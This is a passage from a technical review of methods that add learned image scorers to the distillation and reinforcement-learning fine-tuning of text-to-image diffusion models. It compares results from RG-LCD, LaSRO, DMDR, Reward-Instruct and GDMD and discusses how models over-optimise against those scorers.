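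The pictures became incoherent when classifier-free guidance was used in both generation and training. Without guidance in either, the scores rose steadily, but the generator gradually lost the ability to reproduce artistic styles and celebrities' faces. The solution was to generate pictures with guidance but leave it out of the training loss, which made the pictures good enough to score reliably and kept training stable.

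The team trained a separate model for editing pictures and combined the two by distillation. A student, starting from the base model, generates pictures and at each step learns to match the appropriate teacher's prediction from the same half-finished picture. The teachers use guidance, which requires a second network run, and the student learns to match them without it. In the example pictures, the combined model did better than a single model trained on both tasks together.

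On Qwen-Image-Bench, an automatic judge's overall score rose from 55.23 to 57.84 out of 100, with the largest gain, 6.72 points, in creative generation. Votes from a text-to-image arena, where users choose between anonymous pictures, are better evidence because they do not come from another learned scorer. There, the Elo rating rose from 1115 to 1193. On the usual Elo scale, a 78-point lead means users would prefer the trained model's picture to the base model's about 61% of the time.

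## Adding a scorer to consistency distillation

Fine-tuning raises the scores of a generator's pictures, but the generator still needs dozens of steps to produce each one. Distillation uses this generator as a teacher and trains a student model to imitate it in one to four steps.

Some researchers think a scorer takes the least computation to add during distillation. Ordinary gradient training involves a long chain of sampling steps. In consistency distillation, the student already predicts a finished picture in a single step at every training update, so the gradient passes through its network only once. The score can also make up for quality that the student loses by using fewer steps. Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation*, measured this loss with HPSv2.1. The teacher averaged 25.1 with 50 steps, and a student distilled without a scorer averaged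 20.2 with four.

The computational case for adding a scorer during distillation has weakened since then. SERF, Passaro and colleagues' method, also avoids the long chain, and it works on an undistilled generator. It still works when it draws its training pictures in only five steps. Adding a scorer during distillation therefore saves the most computation for developers who plan to distil their generator anyway and would otherwise need a separate fine-tuning stage.

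### One endpoint for every point on a path

With the standard sampler, a given prompt and starting noise always lead along the same path to the same picture. A consistency model learns to jump from any point on that path straight to its end:

f(zₜ, t, c) = f(zₛ, s, c) = z₁,

where zₜ and zₛ are two points on one path and z₁ is the finished latent. As before, t = 0 is pure noise and t = 1 is the picture.

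When an ordinary generator goes from noise to a picture in one large step, it produces an average of many possible pictures. A consistency model is trained to predict the endpoint of a denoising path, and each path has only one endpoint, so the training target is a single picture.

Running the teacher all the way to the endpoint for every training example would be slow. Consistency distillation, which Song and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only one teacher step per example. The teacher moves a noisy latent zₜ a short way along its path, to a slightly cleaner point ẑₛ. The student predicts the endpoint from both, and the loss is the distance d between its two predictions:

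L_CD = average of d(f_θ(zₜ, t, c), f_θ⁻(ẑₛ, s, c)).

The second prediction comes from a copy of the student whose weights θ⁻ are a running average of the student's recent weights. The gradient flows only through the first prediction, so training moves the prediction from the noisier point towards the one from the cleaner point.

A student that always returned the same grey picture would also have a loss of zero. The network's design rules this out by making f return its input unchanged at t = 1. Predictions from points near the finished picture are therefore nearly right from the start, and they become the targets for slightly noisier points. Accuracy spreads back along the path until the student can jump from pure noise to a finished picture.

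Luo and colleagues adapted the method to latents later in 2023 and called the result a latent consistency model. The teacher model uses classifier-free guidance at a randomly chosen scale. The student takes that scale as an input, so the student needs only one network run per step.

A single jump from noise usually gives a rough picture. To improve it, the sampler adds fresh noise, less than it started with, and jumps again. It typically makes two to four jumps in total.

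### The loss and the training loop

Li and colleagues' method, RG-LCD, adds one term to the distillation loss:

L = L_LCD − β·J, with J(θ) = E[r(D(f_θ(zₜ, t, c)), c)].

L_LCD is the consistency loss for latents, D is the decoder, and J is the average score of the student's one-step predictions. The weight β sets how strongly the score counts. The distillation loss serves as the anchor, since it keeps pulling the student towards the teacher's pictures. Each update works as follows:

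1. Take a captioned photograph or other web picture, encode it as a latent, and add a random amount of noise.
2. Let the teacher take one guided step towards a cleaner latent.
3. Predict the endpoint from the noisier latent with the student and from the cleaner one with its averaged copy, and measure the distance between the predictions.
4. Decode the student's prediction and score the resulting picture with the caption as its prompt.
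5. Subtract β times the score from the distance, update the student's weights along the gradient, and then update the averaged copy.

Li and colleagues distilled Stable Diffusion 2.1 in this way for 10,000 updates on a collection of 12 million captioned web pictures. They used β = 1 for HPSv2.1 and ImageReward, and β = 5 for CLIP and PickScore. The extra term reduced the number of pictures that eight A100 processors could handle per update from 256 to 40, because the gradient calculation had to include the decoder and scorer.

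### Two steps against the teacher's fifty

Li and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare the students' pictures with the teacher's. The workers saw pairs for 1,632 prompts from PartiPrompts, a general test set, and the 3,200 prompts in HPSv2's test set. For each pair, they chose which picture they preferred overall, which was more attractive, and which fitted the prompt better. Overall, they preferred the pictures that the scorer-trained students made in two steps to those the teacher made in 50.

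This is strong evidence that training with a scorer can offset the quality lost in distillation. It doesn't show that the speedup sacrificed no quality, because the teacher wasn't trained with a scorer. A teacher fine-tuned on HPSv2.1 might have beaten both the original teacher and the student.

Li and colleagues also tried two other teachers and had GPT-4o grade the pictures out of 10 using a procedure called VIEScore. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the teacher, the four-step student trained with HPSv2.1 scored 7.11, an ordinary four-step student scored 6.02, and the teacher scored 6.45 with 25 steps. With the stronger SDXL as the teacher, the scores were 7.64, 6.65 and 7.83. Adding the scorer closed most but not all of the gap between the ordinary student and SDXL, although in that test they trained only a small adapter, not the full network.

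Surprisingly, the student trained with CLIP did at least as well in the human study against the teacher and the ordinary student as the one trained with HPSv2.1, even though CLIP had no training on human preferences. On HPSv2's prompts, people preferred the CLIP student's four-step pictures to the teacher's in 59.4% of comparisons, and to the ordinary student's in 81.7%. For the HPSv2.1 student, the shares were 57.1% and 69.0%. People did not compare the CLIP and HPSv2.1 students with each other. The HPSv2.1 student did much better on attractiveness than on fitting the prompt, while the CLIP student was slightly weaker on attractiveness than on the other two questions.

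### High scores on noisy pictures

HPSv2.1 itself gives a different ranking. The table shows its average score for four-step pictures in four styles, and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, lower is better) on everyday captions. The last two columns are for students trained through a proxy scorer, described below.

| Scorer used in training | HPSv2.1 | FID | HPSv2.1 with proxy | FID with proxy |
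|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.05 | – | – |
| CLIP | 27.5 | 19.22 | – | – |
| PickScore | 29.1 | 22.02 | 24.0 | 16.27 |
| ImageReward | 31.7 | 42.69 | 26.9 | 17.20 |
| HPSv2.1 | 34.0 | 25.11 | 28.2 | 17.52 |
| Teacher with 50 steps | 25.1 | 12.66 | – | – |

A higher FID doesn't prove that pictures are worse. The HPSv2.1 student has a higher FID than the ordinary student, and people still preferred its pictures. The student trained on ImageReward is a clearer case of over-optimisation, because Li and colleagues saw fine, grainy noise all over its pictures. Its FID more than doubled, and was higher with four steps (42.69) than with two (32.12).

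HPSv2.1 was not used to train that student, yet it scored the student's images well above the teacher's, so judging with a second scorer did not reveal the damage.

Li and colleagues suspect that image resizing is responsible. HPSv2.1 shrinks each picture to 224 by 224 pixels before scoring it. The teacher generates images at 768 by 768, so each pixel the scorer receives combines about 12 original pixels, and fine noise largely averages out. Li and colleagues recommend that future scorers work at full resolution or directly on latents.

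Resizing can explain why HPSv2.1 does not penalise the noise, but it can't be the whole reason that the noise appears. All four scorers shrink their input to the same size, and only ImageReward produced noise. When Li and colleagues raised β to extreme values, the other three led to different faults:

| Scorer | Effect of a very large β |
|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Saturated colours, and repeated copies of the objects in the prompt |
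| PickScore | Muted colours |
| CLIP | Words from the prompt drawn into the picture |

CLIP has this fault because a picture that contains the prompt's own words matches the prompt very well. Li and colleagues conclude that scorers trained on preferences favour looks over accuracy when optimised too far, while CLIP does the reverse. A moderate β isn't always safe either. RG-LCD collapsed when trained with HPSv2.1 in a later test, which the next section covers.

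### A proxy scorer for latents

To prevent the noise, Li and colleagues placed a second network, a latent proxy scorer, between the student and the original scorer, which they call the expert. The proxy takes a latent and a prompt and returns a score. They train it to agree with the expert, and the student learns only from the proxy's gradient.

The proxy consists of CLIP's text encoder and a new encoder for latents. Li and colleagues first trained the new encoder to match latents with captions, as CLIP does with pictures. Then, during distillation, they updated the proxy alongside the student. Every update already supplies three latents for one prompt: the real picture z₀, the student's prediction z₁ and the averaged copy's prediction z₂. These form three pairs. For each pair, the proxy's scores r_L give a probability of preferring the first latent,

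P_ij = σ((r_L(z_i, c) − r_L(z_j, c))/τ_L),

and the expert's scores for the decoded pictures give a probability Q_ij in the same way, with its own temperature τ_E. A lower temperature makes the preference more decisive. The proxy's loss is the sum of the KL divergences over the three pairs:

L_proxy = KL(P₀₁ ‖ Q₀₁) + KL(P₀₂ ‖ Q₀₂) + KL(P₁₂ ‖ Q₁₂).

If the proxy prefers the first latent with probability 0.6 and the expert with probability 0.9, that pair contributes 0.6·log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4·log(0.4/0.1) = 0.31 nats. The contribution is zero when the two probabilities are equal.

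The expert only has to return scores, so it can be a model without a usable gradient, or one that only picks the better of two pictures. The decoder still has to run before the expert can score a picture, but the gradient no longer passes through it, which saves memory.

With the proxy, the ImageReward student's FID fell from 42.69 to 17.20, better than the ordinary student's 19.05, and the grainy noise disappeared. Its HPSv2.1 score fell from 31.7 to 26.9, which is still above the teacher's. The proxy also improved FID for the PickScore and HPSv2.1 students, but again lowered their HPSv2.1 scores, by about five or six points.

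Li and colleagues credit the proxy with preventing over-optimisation. The proxy may only have weakened the optimisation, since every score fell along with the FID. To separate these explanations, they would have had to lower β without a proxy until the scores matched, and then compare the pictures. Their human study covered only students trained without the proxy, so there is no direct evidence that people prefer the cleaner, lower-scoring pictures.

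### Reinforcement learning after distillation

A developer can also distil first and add the scorer afterwards. In *RL for Consistency Models*, Oertell, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the student's short chain of steps to speed up reinforcement learning. Their method, RLCM, needs no special sampler because a consistency model already adds fresh noise after every jump except the last. Each new latent therefore follows a bell curve around the student's prediction, so DDPO's update applies directly.

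RLCM used eight jumps for most tasks, whereas DDPO usually uses about 50 denoising steps. On the aesthetic score, RLCM trained 17 times faster than DDPO, and the finished model generated a picture in about a quarter of the time. RLCM also improved more from the same number of scored pictures on three of four tasks. On the fourth, prompt matching, the student started behind the diffusion model, and training closed the gap.

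RLCM has no penalty for moving away from the original student, and Oertell and colleagues report overfitting to the scorer. The student they trained for the aesthetic score produced pictures with very similar backgrounds. They suggest adding a KL penalty.

Shekhar and Zhang (2025), in *ROCM*, did so, and also replaced the policy gradient with the scorer's own gradient. Eight steps are few enough to send it back through the whole chain. At each step that adds noise, their loss includes a penalty for the distance between the trained student's prediction and the original student's. They trained on HPSv2 and judged with other scorers:

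| Generator | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, 20 steps, no scorer | 21.59 | 0.33 |
| Consistency student, 8 steps, no scorer | 21.18 | 0.02 |
| Student with RLCM | 21.39 | 0.51 |
| Student with ROCM, no penalty | 21.29 | 0.30 |
| Student with ROCM and KL penalty | 21.69 | 0.65 |

The student with the penalty did better than the slower diffusion model on both measures, so a scorer can make up for lost quality after distillation as well as during it. Ten participants who compared 300 pairs of pictures also preferred ROCM to RLCM overall, especially for their looks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RLCM, because Shekhar and Zhang trained every method on one picture at a time, which is too few for a policy gradient to work well.

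As Shekhar and Zhang weakened the penalty, human preference for the pictures rose and then fell, while the scorer's predictions kept rising.

RLCM's recipe is not enough for newer students. A MeanFlow generator can jump from any point on a path to any later point, and it adds no noise along the way, so it poses the same problem for reinforcement learning as the standard flow sampler. Flow-GRPO's solution works only for small steps, and adding noise after a long jump gives the generator latents unlike those it was trained on. *Flow-Map GRPO* (Li, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) offers two solutions. One jumps to the finished picture and then adds noise back to the intended level, as consistency models do. The other adds a small correction and a little noise to the latent. Training with five steps improved lettering, PickScore and GenEval results for students based on FLUX.

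### Learning a gradient for two-step students

The last jump in RLCM adds no noise, so the policy gradient can't train it directly. This hardly matters with eight jumps, but with two it leaves half the process without direct training. In *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024) identify two further problems. A two-step student adds noise only once, so the pictures it produces from a given starting noise are much alike, and training has little to compare. The second jump also covers so much of the path that a tiny change in its input can greatly change the picture and its score. When they slightly changed noisy latents, they found that the score became more sensitive as the noise level rose.

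Their method, LaSRO, gives the student a gradient even when the scorer has none. Like the proxy in RG-LCD, its surrogate scorer works on latents, but it is built from the encoder half of a diffusion network. LaSRO has two stages:

1. Draw pictures with the two-step student and rank them with the original scorer. Train the surrogate on pairs of better and worse latents with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the results of both the first and the second jump.
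2. Train the student to raise the surrogate's score. As the student's pictures change, keep retraining the surrogate on new ones, and keep the distillation loss as an anchor.

Jia and colleagues tested LaSRO on a student distilled from SSD-1B, a smaller version of SDXL. Using LaSRO to train the student on ImageReward raised its two-step score from 0.781 to 0.998. With two steps, RLCM reached 0.830, a variant of Diffusion-DPO reached 0.821, and a method that repeatedly distils the best of several pictures reached 0.836. LaSRO scored 0.946 with one step, higher than any of the other methods scored with two.

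ImageReward was both the target and the main measure of results, so these figures mostly show how well each method optimises it. As a check on quality, Jia and colleagues chose the version of each student with the lowest FID. Raising the ImageReward score further worsened FID, though LaSRO balanced the two better than the other methods.

The LaSRO paper also criticises how RG-LCD applies its score. RG-LCD adds random amounts of noise to real pictures and scores the student's predictions from them, so the student sometimes starts from a picture that is almost finished. In use, it has to start from pure noise. LaSRO scores only pictures generated from pure noise, which worked better for two-step generation in the paper's test. Replacing LaSRO's diffusion encoder with CLIP or BLIP gave worse results.

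More surprisingly, the surrogate also worked better than ImageReward's own gradient. Jia and colleagues attribute this partly to the surrogate's robustness to errors in the scores. Even with the original gradient, they did not see the grainy noise that had led Li and colleagues to build a proxy. They suggest this is because they tuned the student after distillation instead of during it. The two studies also used different students and teachers, so the cause remains uncertain.

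LaSRO took 480 GPU-hours, far more than SERF used on a different generator. Training the surrogate took 12 hours on eight H100 processors, and tuning the student took another 48. LaSRO's main advantage is that it works with scorers that have no gradient. On one task with such a scorer, giving objects the attributes named in the prompt, Jia and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning methods became unstable, while LaSRO still improved the results.

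Consistency distillation may itself limit what a scorer can add. *ReDiF* (2025) used reinforcement learning to add a reward for the finished picture to three kinds of distillation. The reward improved FID for progressive distillation, which repeatedly trains students to take fewer steps, and for DMD2, which matches the teacher's overall distribution of pictures. It did not improve FID for consistency distillation, whose results also varied more between runs. The suggested explanation is that consistency distillation ties the student more closely to the teacher's individual paths than the other two methods do, which leaves little room to find better pictures.

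## Distribution matching with a scorer, and whether the scorer alone is enough

Distribution matching distillation (DMD) lets the student turn a given starting noise into any picture, as long as the student's pictures as a whole have the same distribution as the teacher's. The student doesn't have to match the teacher's individual paths. Yin and colleagues published the method in 2024, and several companies now use it to make fast versions of large generators.

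### Comparing two score functions

DMD relies on the score function of a distribution, which is unrelated to the score a scorer gives a picture. The score function is the gradient of the log-density, s(x) = ∇ log p(x). It has one entry for every number in the picture or latent, and it gives the direction in which pictures become more probable fastest.

A flow or diffusion network already supplies the score function of noisy pictures. In the flow notation, with xₜ − t·v as the network's estimate of the noise in the blend,

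s(xₜ, t, c) = −(xₜ − t·v(xₜ, t, c)) / (1 − t).

DMD needs this function for the teacher's pictures, s_T, and for the student's own, s_S. The teacher provides the first directly. The student only turns noise into finished pictures, so a separate auxiliary model has to learn the second. The literature calls this model the fake score model or the critic. Training repeats four operations:

1. The student makes pictures from fresh noise.
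2. The auxiliary model trains on these pictures in the ordinary way, as if they were its dataset.
3. The program adds noise to the student's pictures and runs both the teacher and the auxiliary model on them.
4. The student's weights change so that each picture moves along the difference between the two score functions.

With G_θ for the student and w(t) for a positive weight, the gradient of the KL divergence is

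∇_θ KL = −E[w(t)·(s_T(xₜ) − s_S(xₜ))ᵀ·∂G_θ/∂θ].

Substituting the formula for s gives s_T − s_S = t/(1 − t)·(v_T − v_S), so the student learns from the difference between two networks' outputs for the same noisy picture.

A one-dimensional example shows why both terms are necessary. Suppose the teacher's outputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so that s_T = −x. If the student's outputs have mean 2 and the same variance, then s_S = 2 − x and the difference s_T − s_S is −2 everywhere, so every output moves left by the same amount. If the student has the right mean but a variance of only 1/4, then s_S = −4x and the difference is 3x, which pushes the outputs apart. With the teacher's term alone, every output would slide to 0, the teacher's most probable value.

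DMD does not fully prevent such narrowing, because it minimises KL(student ‖ teacher), which heavily penalises pictures that the teacher would rarely make but only lightly penalises omissions. If the teacher makes two types of picture equally often and the student makes only one of them, the divergence is just log 2, or 0.69 nats. *Distribution Matching Distillation Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured variety in pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium as an average perceptual distance. This fell from 0.684 to 0.566 with DMD alone and to 0.555 with scorers added, so most of the loss of variety came from distillation.

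The quality of a multi-step student's pictures differs from step to step, so the auxiliary model must track several distributions. *A Better Critic Matters for Distribution Matching Distillation* (2026) reports better pictures from conditioning the auxiliary model on the student's step. DMD2, Yin and colleagues' own successor to DMD, adds a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the student's pictures from real ones.

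### Adding a scorer to the match

A student that copies its teacher perfectly also copies the teacher's bad pictures. The remedy is to aim for the teacher's reward-tilted distribution, p∗ = p_T·exp(λ·r)/Z. The divergence from this target splits just as it did with the base model as the reference:

KL(p_θ ‖ p∗) = E[log p_θ − log p_T − λ·r + log Z] = KL(p_θ ‖ p_T) − λ·E[r] + log Z.

Minimising it therefore means matching the teacher and raising the average score at the same time. If the scorer supplies a gradient, each of the student's pictures moves along

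s_T − s_S + λ·∇r.

In the one-dimensional example, let the score be r(x) = x and let λ = 0.5. For a student with mean m and variance 1, the matching term pushes the mean by −m and the score pushes it by +0.5. The mean stops moving when these cancel, at m = 0.5, which is exactly the mean of the tilted distribution.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use this derivation in *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* to justify their method, RTDMD, but the combined objective is older. In *Diff-Instruct++*, Luo (2024) trained one-step students to maximise a score minus β times their divergence from a diffusion model, summed over all noise levels. This is the same objective with λ = 1/β. Luo's method needs prompts but no pictures. Luo calls the auxiliary model a teaching assistant.

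Luo also showed that distilling a teacher with classifier-free guidance already amounts to training on a reward. Take as the reward the log of how much more probable a noisy picture becomes once the model has the prompt, summed over noise levels. Its gradient is s_T(xₜ | c) − s_T(xₜ | ∅), and adding λ times this to the teacher's score function gives

s_T(xₜ | ∅) + (1 + λ)·[s_T(xₜ | c) − s_T(xₜ | ∅)],

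which is guidance at a scale of 1 + λ. A guidance scale of 4.5 therefore corresponds to a reward weight of 3.5. Most students learn from guided teachers, so their target is tilted towards the prompt before anyone adds a scorer.

Luo trained a one-step student with ImageReward as the scorer and the small generator PixArt-α as the teacher. The student reached an ImageReward score of 1.24, compared with 0.82 for the teacher with 25 steps. The two differed much less on measures not used in training. The student scored 28.48 on HPSv2, compared with the teacher's 28.25, and scored slightly lower than the teacher on PickScore and CLIP.

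RTDMD extends the idea to four steps. As in RLCM, the last jump adds no noise, so a policy gradient cannot train it directly. Huang and colleagues combine GRPO's estimate for the noisy jumps with the scorer's own gradient for the last. They also give all the pictures in a group the same noise except at two randomly chosen jumps, so that differences in score come from those two jumps.

Their ablations on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium suggest that these refinements matter less than the distribution matching itself. Replacing plain GRPO with the full combination raised PickScore, one of the training rewards, from 23.31 to 23.57. Making the auxiliary model's predictions agree at neighbouring noise levels, so that it tracks the student better, raised PickScore from 22.01 to 23.57.

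### The argument for dropping distillation

The matching term takes a lot of compute because it requires training an auxiliary model alongside the student. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards Are Enough for Fast Photo-Realistic Text-to-image Generation*, argue that developers can omit the term. Their method, Reward-Instruct, was originally called R0.

They argue, in part, that modern prompts are so detailed that no two training pictures share one, so the data hardly define a distribution of pictures for a given prompt. They propose to treat generation as a search for pictures that several scorers all rate highly, and they accept that the results may vary little. This suits a user who wants one good picture, but the distribution still matters to someone who asks for four different ones.

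Luo and colleagues also give empirical evidence. In their own implementation of Diff-Instruct++, the reward gradient was far larger than the distillation gradient throughout training, and the two pointed in increasingly different directions. They conclude that the reward drives the training and that distillation has come to hold it back while using a lot of compute.

When the student has reached the tilted distribution, the two average gradients are equal and opposite, as at m = 0.5 in the example above. A reward gradient that stays much larger therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that training has not come near this balance. One possible reason is the reward weight, which was as high as 10 for PixArt-α and 1,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the original experiments. The smaller gradient can still matter a great deal if it is the only one that opposes a particular error.

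As further evidence, Luo and colleagues trained RG-LCD and Diff-Instruct++ on HPSv2.1, and both produced badly distorted pictures. The scorer alone cannot explain the distortion, because people liked the pictures when Li and colleagues trained RG-LCD on HPSv2.1 at a moderate weight. But the result does show that, at some settings, a distillation loss does not prevent distortion.

Reward-Instruct replaces the distillation loss with three other restraints:

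- A weight penalty, ‖θ − θ_base‖², keeps the student's weights near those of the original generator.
- Random sampling noise varies how the student gets from one step to the next. After each jump, the sampler adds back η·ε_pred + √(1 − η²)·ε, where ε_pred is the noise that the network has just predicted and ε is fresh. Training draws η at random between 0 and 1 at every step, so the student has to produce good pictures under many samplers.
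- Several scorers act together. The method divides each scorer's gradient by its own length before adding them up, so that none dominates. With a plain weighted sum, the CLIP score failed to rise.

Using several scorers assumes that they agree on good pictures but make different errors. The student made poor pictures when trained on HPSv2.1, ImageReward or CLIP alone, without random noise and with a weak penalty, but reasonable ones when trained on all three. The scorers may still share some errors, because HPSv2.1 is a fine-tuned CLIP model and all three work on small versions of the picture.

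The table gives results for students based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Hyper-SD is a public student that its developers distilled before training it on a scorer.

| Generator | Steps | HPSv2.1 | CLIP | ImageReward | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25 | 30.19 | 34.28 | 0.81 | 29.11 |
| Hyper-SD | 4 | 30.24 | 31.49 | 0.90 | 30.32 |
| RG-LCD | 4 | 31.44 | 29.14 | 0.67 | 52.01 |
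| Diff-Instruct++ | 4 | 31.83 | 29.22 | 0.72 | 55.52 |
| Reward-Instruct | 4 | 33.70 | 32.13 | 1.22 | 33.79 |
| Reward-Instruct, scoring every step | 4 | 34.37 | 32.97 | 1.27 | 37.53 |

Reward-Instruct clearly beats the two methods that Luo and colleagues criticise, though they tested their own versions of both. Its largest gains are on scorers used in training. On FID, which was not used in training, it does worse than both the base model and Hyper-SD. Scoring the prediction at every step speeds up training and raises all three scores, but worsens FID further.

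The paper's title also overstates what the method does. Reward-Instruct starts from the weights of a trained diffusion model and uses that model's guidance signal as an extra reward. For large pictures, it adds a signal from comparing the original model with a copy fine-tuned on low-resolution images. Without the weight penalty, the student drifted towards bad pictures even with several scorers. The experiments show that a developer can replace the matching term with an anchor that takes less compute, but they don't show that the scorers are enough without any anchor.

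### The argument for keeping it

Jiang and colleagues' method, DMDR, minimises the DMD loss plus a weighted reward loss, which can come from ReFL, DPO or GRPO. They hold that the DMD term stops the student from exploiting the scorer.

They argue that the original teacher is a better anchor than the distilled student. A developer who distils first and adds the scorer later would normally hold the student near its state after distillation, which is a poor reference because it has already lost some of the teacher's variety. *Reinforcing Few-Step Diffusion Models via Shadow Posterior Matching* (2026) makes the same point, adding that staying near the distilled copy does not prevent exploitation. The matching term uses the original teacher as its reference instead. If the reward moves a picture into a region where the teacher would rarely put one, s_T and s_S differ greatly there and the matching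 term pushes back harder.

They tested this on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, using ReFL with HPSv2.1. After 1,000 updates of pure distillation, one run continued with the reward alone and another with both losses. The reward-only run scored highest on its training prompts, but its score on new prompts levelled off and its result collapsed on DPG-Bench, which tests how well pictures follow long prompts. The joint run improved both its score on new prompts and its DPG-Bench result.

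This is good evidence that a few-step student needs an anchor while it trains on a scorer. It does not settle the dispute with Reward-Instruct, because no run in the comparison replaced distillation with a weight penalty, random sampling noise and several scorers together. Luo and colleagues compared their method with RG-LCD and Diff-Instruct++, neither of which matches a four-step student as carefully as DMDR does.

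Jiang and colleagues also compared joint training with applying the reward to the slow generator:

| Training | HPSv2.1 | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward training of the many-step generator | 31.06 | 86.43 |
| The same, followed by distillation | 30.42 | 85.92 |
| Few-step student, both losses together | 31.42 | 86.08 |

Joint training gives the highest HPSv2.1 score, but HPSv2.1 was also its training target. On DPG-Bench, an independent test, the slow generator remains ahead. The fairest comparison is between the two fast students, where joint training leads by 1.00 on HPSv2.1 and by only 0.16 on DPG-Bench. Joint training has a clearer advantage in speed, since making pictures for training took roughly a tenth as long as with the slow generator.

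The anchor is also less effective when the reward weight is high. With a weight of 0.5, the student scored 32.11 on HPSv2.1 and 85.30 on DPG-Bench. With a weight of 2, HPSv2.1 rose to 32.77, but DPG-Bench fell to 82.48, about where it had been before the joint stage.

Early in distillation, the student's pictures are too poor for their scores to be a reliable direct training target, so in this phase DMDR uses the score r only to multiply the matching update by exp(r/b), where b is the highest score in the batch. Training improves faster at first and then stalls, probably because the update is zero wherever s_T and s_S agree, whatever the multiplier. A student that matched the teacher exactly would stay there, so the weighting can change which errors the student corrects soonest but cannot move it beyond the teacher. *Reinforcing Few-Step Diffusion Models via Shadow Posterior Matching* raises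 this objection against reward-weighted methods in general.

With direct reward training added, DMDR's four-step students slightly outperformed their teachers on GenEval for all three generators tested. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the overall score rose from 0.62 to 0.65, but the score for placing objects fell from 0.34 to 0.27 and the score for counting fell from 0.63 to 0.57. The placement score also fell for the other two generators. HPSv2.1 is a relative of HPSv2, which cannot distinguish "above" from "below", so it did not reward the students for keeping their ability to place objects.

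DMDR was also used with Decoupled-DMD, a variant of DMD, to produce Z-Image-Turbo, the widely used fast version of Alibaba's six-billion-parameter generator Z-Image. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Z-Image-Turbo with four steps scored 0.756 on GenEval and 12.9 on HPSv3, against 0.656 and 10.1 for the full Z-Image. These figures are more trustworthy because a different team obtained them, but they don't separate DMDR's contribution from that of the rest of the model's training.

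### Scoring the distillation step

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) criticise DMDR in *GDMD*, pointing out that the reward and the matching term can conflict and that DMDR cannot add the reward in full until the student produces usable pictures.

Their method, GDMD, scores the change that distillation proposes. The matching update can be written as a step from the student's picture x towards a target, x_tar = x + (s_T − s_S). GDMD decodes this target and compares its score with that of x. A DiffusionNFT-type loss then pulls the student towards the target if it scores higher and pushes the student away if it scores lower. Different noise levels and successive versions of the auxiliary model supply several candidate targets for each picture. The targets also look better than the student's early pictures. During the first 1,000 updates, an object detector found the right objects in 58% of the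 targets and 51% of the student's pictures.

GDMD computes several targets, so each update takes 77% longer than DMDR's. But it did better on every scorer in Dong and colleagues' tests, including three not used in training. Jiang and colleagues, who introduced DMDR, report an HP score of 32.1 for it and 27.4 for DMD2, which uses no scorer, with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium as the teacher. In Dong and colleagues' tests, reproductions of both methods scored 29.4.

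GDMD has the best evidence from human raters in this dispute. Dong and colleagues showed 137 participants pictures from five models for each of 20 prompts. GDMD's four-step student beat its teacher 55.1% of the time on quality and 57.4% on match to the prompt, although the teacher used 100 network evaluations. The student beat DMDR 62.7% and 56.0% of the time, respectively.

The table compares each method's student with its slow teacher. It separates scores that the method trained on from those that it did not.

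| Student | Measures used in training | Measures not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Diff-Instruct++, PixArt-α | ImageReward 0.82 → 1.24 | HPSv2 28.25 → 28.48; CLIP 31.20 → 30.80 |
| Reward-Instruct, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | HPSv2.1 31.37 → 34.04 | Aesthetic 5.84 → 6.27; FID 28.72 → 31.97 (worse) |
| DMDR, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | HPSv2.1 28.40 → 32.11 | GenEval 0.62 → 0.65; DPG-Bench 84.08 → 85.30 |
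| GDMD, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | HPSv2 28.1 → 30.8 | PickScore 22.32 → 22.46; ImageReward 1.08 → 1.27 |
| RTDMD, FLUX.2 4B | HPSv2 27.7 → 35.2; GenEval 0.76 → 0.90 | GenEval2 0.22 → 0.28; lettering 0.61 → 0.69 |

RTDMD shows the difference most clearly. Its student gained 0.14 on GenEval, which was a training reward, and 0.05 on GenEval2, a newer benchmark that was not. Huang and colleagues report that their four-billion-parameter student surpasses the nine-billion-parameter FLUX.2, run with 50 steps, on most measures. The student does lead on the learned scorers and GenEval, but the larger model is still ahead on GenEval2, where it scores 0.36, and on lettering, where it scores 0.74.

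A learned scorer not used in training is only a partial check. When Dong and colleagues raised GDMD's reward weight to 20 times its normal value, the pictures were visibly oversaturated and PickScore fell, but the aesthetic score, which was not a training target, reached its highest level.

Reward-Instruct and DMDR are more alike than their titles suggest, since both need an anchor to limit how far the student follows the scorer. Distribution matching seems the safer anchor, because students trained with it improved on benchmarks that check what is in the picture and, in GDMD's case, in human evaluations. But no experiment here compares the two anchors with the same teacher, scorers and computing time.

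Researchers are now also looking for anchors that take less computation than a full auxiliary model. *DualHeads* (2026) trains two small classifiers on top of a frozen network. One learns how closely a picture resembles a reference set, and the other learns how highly the scorer rates it. The student maximises a combination of both.

### Copying a teacher that has learned from a scorer

A developer could avoid joint training by applying the scorer to the slow generator and then distilling the result. Jiang and colleagues found some loss with this approach, but their comparison did not separate the effect of copying from the effect of using fewer steps.

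In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested how well a student model can copy a reward-trained teacher when both have the same architecture and neither has to generate pictures in fewer steps. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward with Adjoint Matching, then fine-tuned a second copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the ordinary way on pictures the first had generated. The student's ImageReward score stalled well below the teacher's.

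They offer two explanations. Ordinary training shows the student noisy versions of the teacher's pictures. In use, the student starts from its own predictions, so a small early error can take it to half-finished pictures unlike any it has trained on. The training loss also measures squared error, which can be a poor guide to quality, since a few pixels at an edge can decide whether a hand looks right. For a reward between 0 and 1, they prove that the difference in average reward is at most

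ε·L_r·(e^{L_v} − 1)/L_v,

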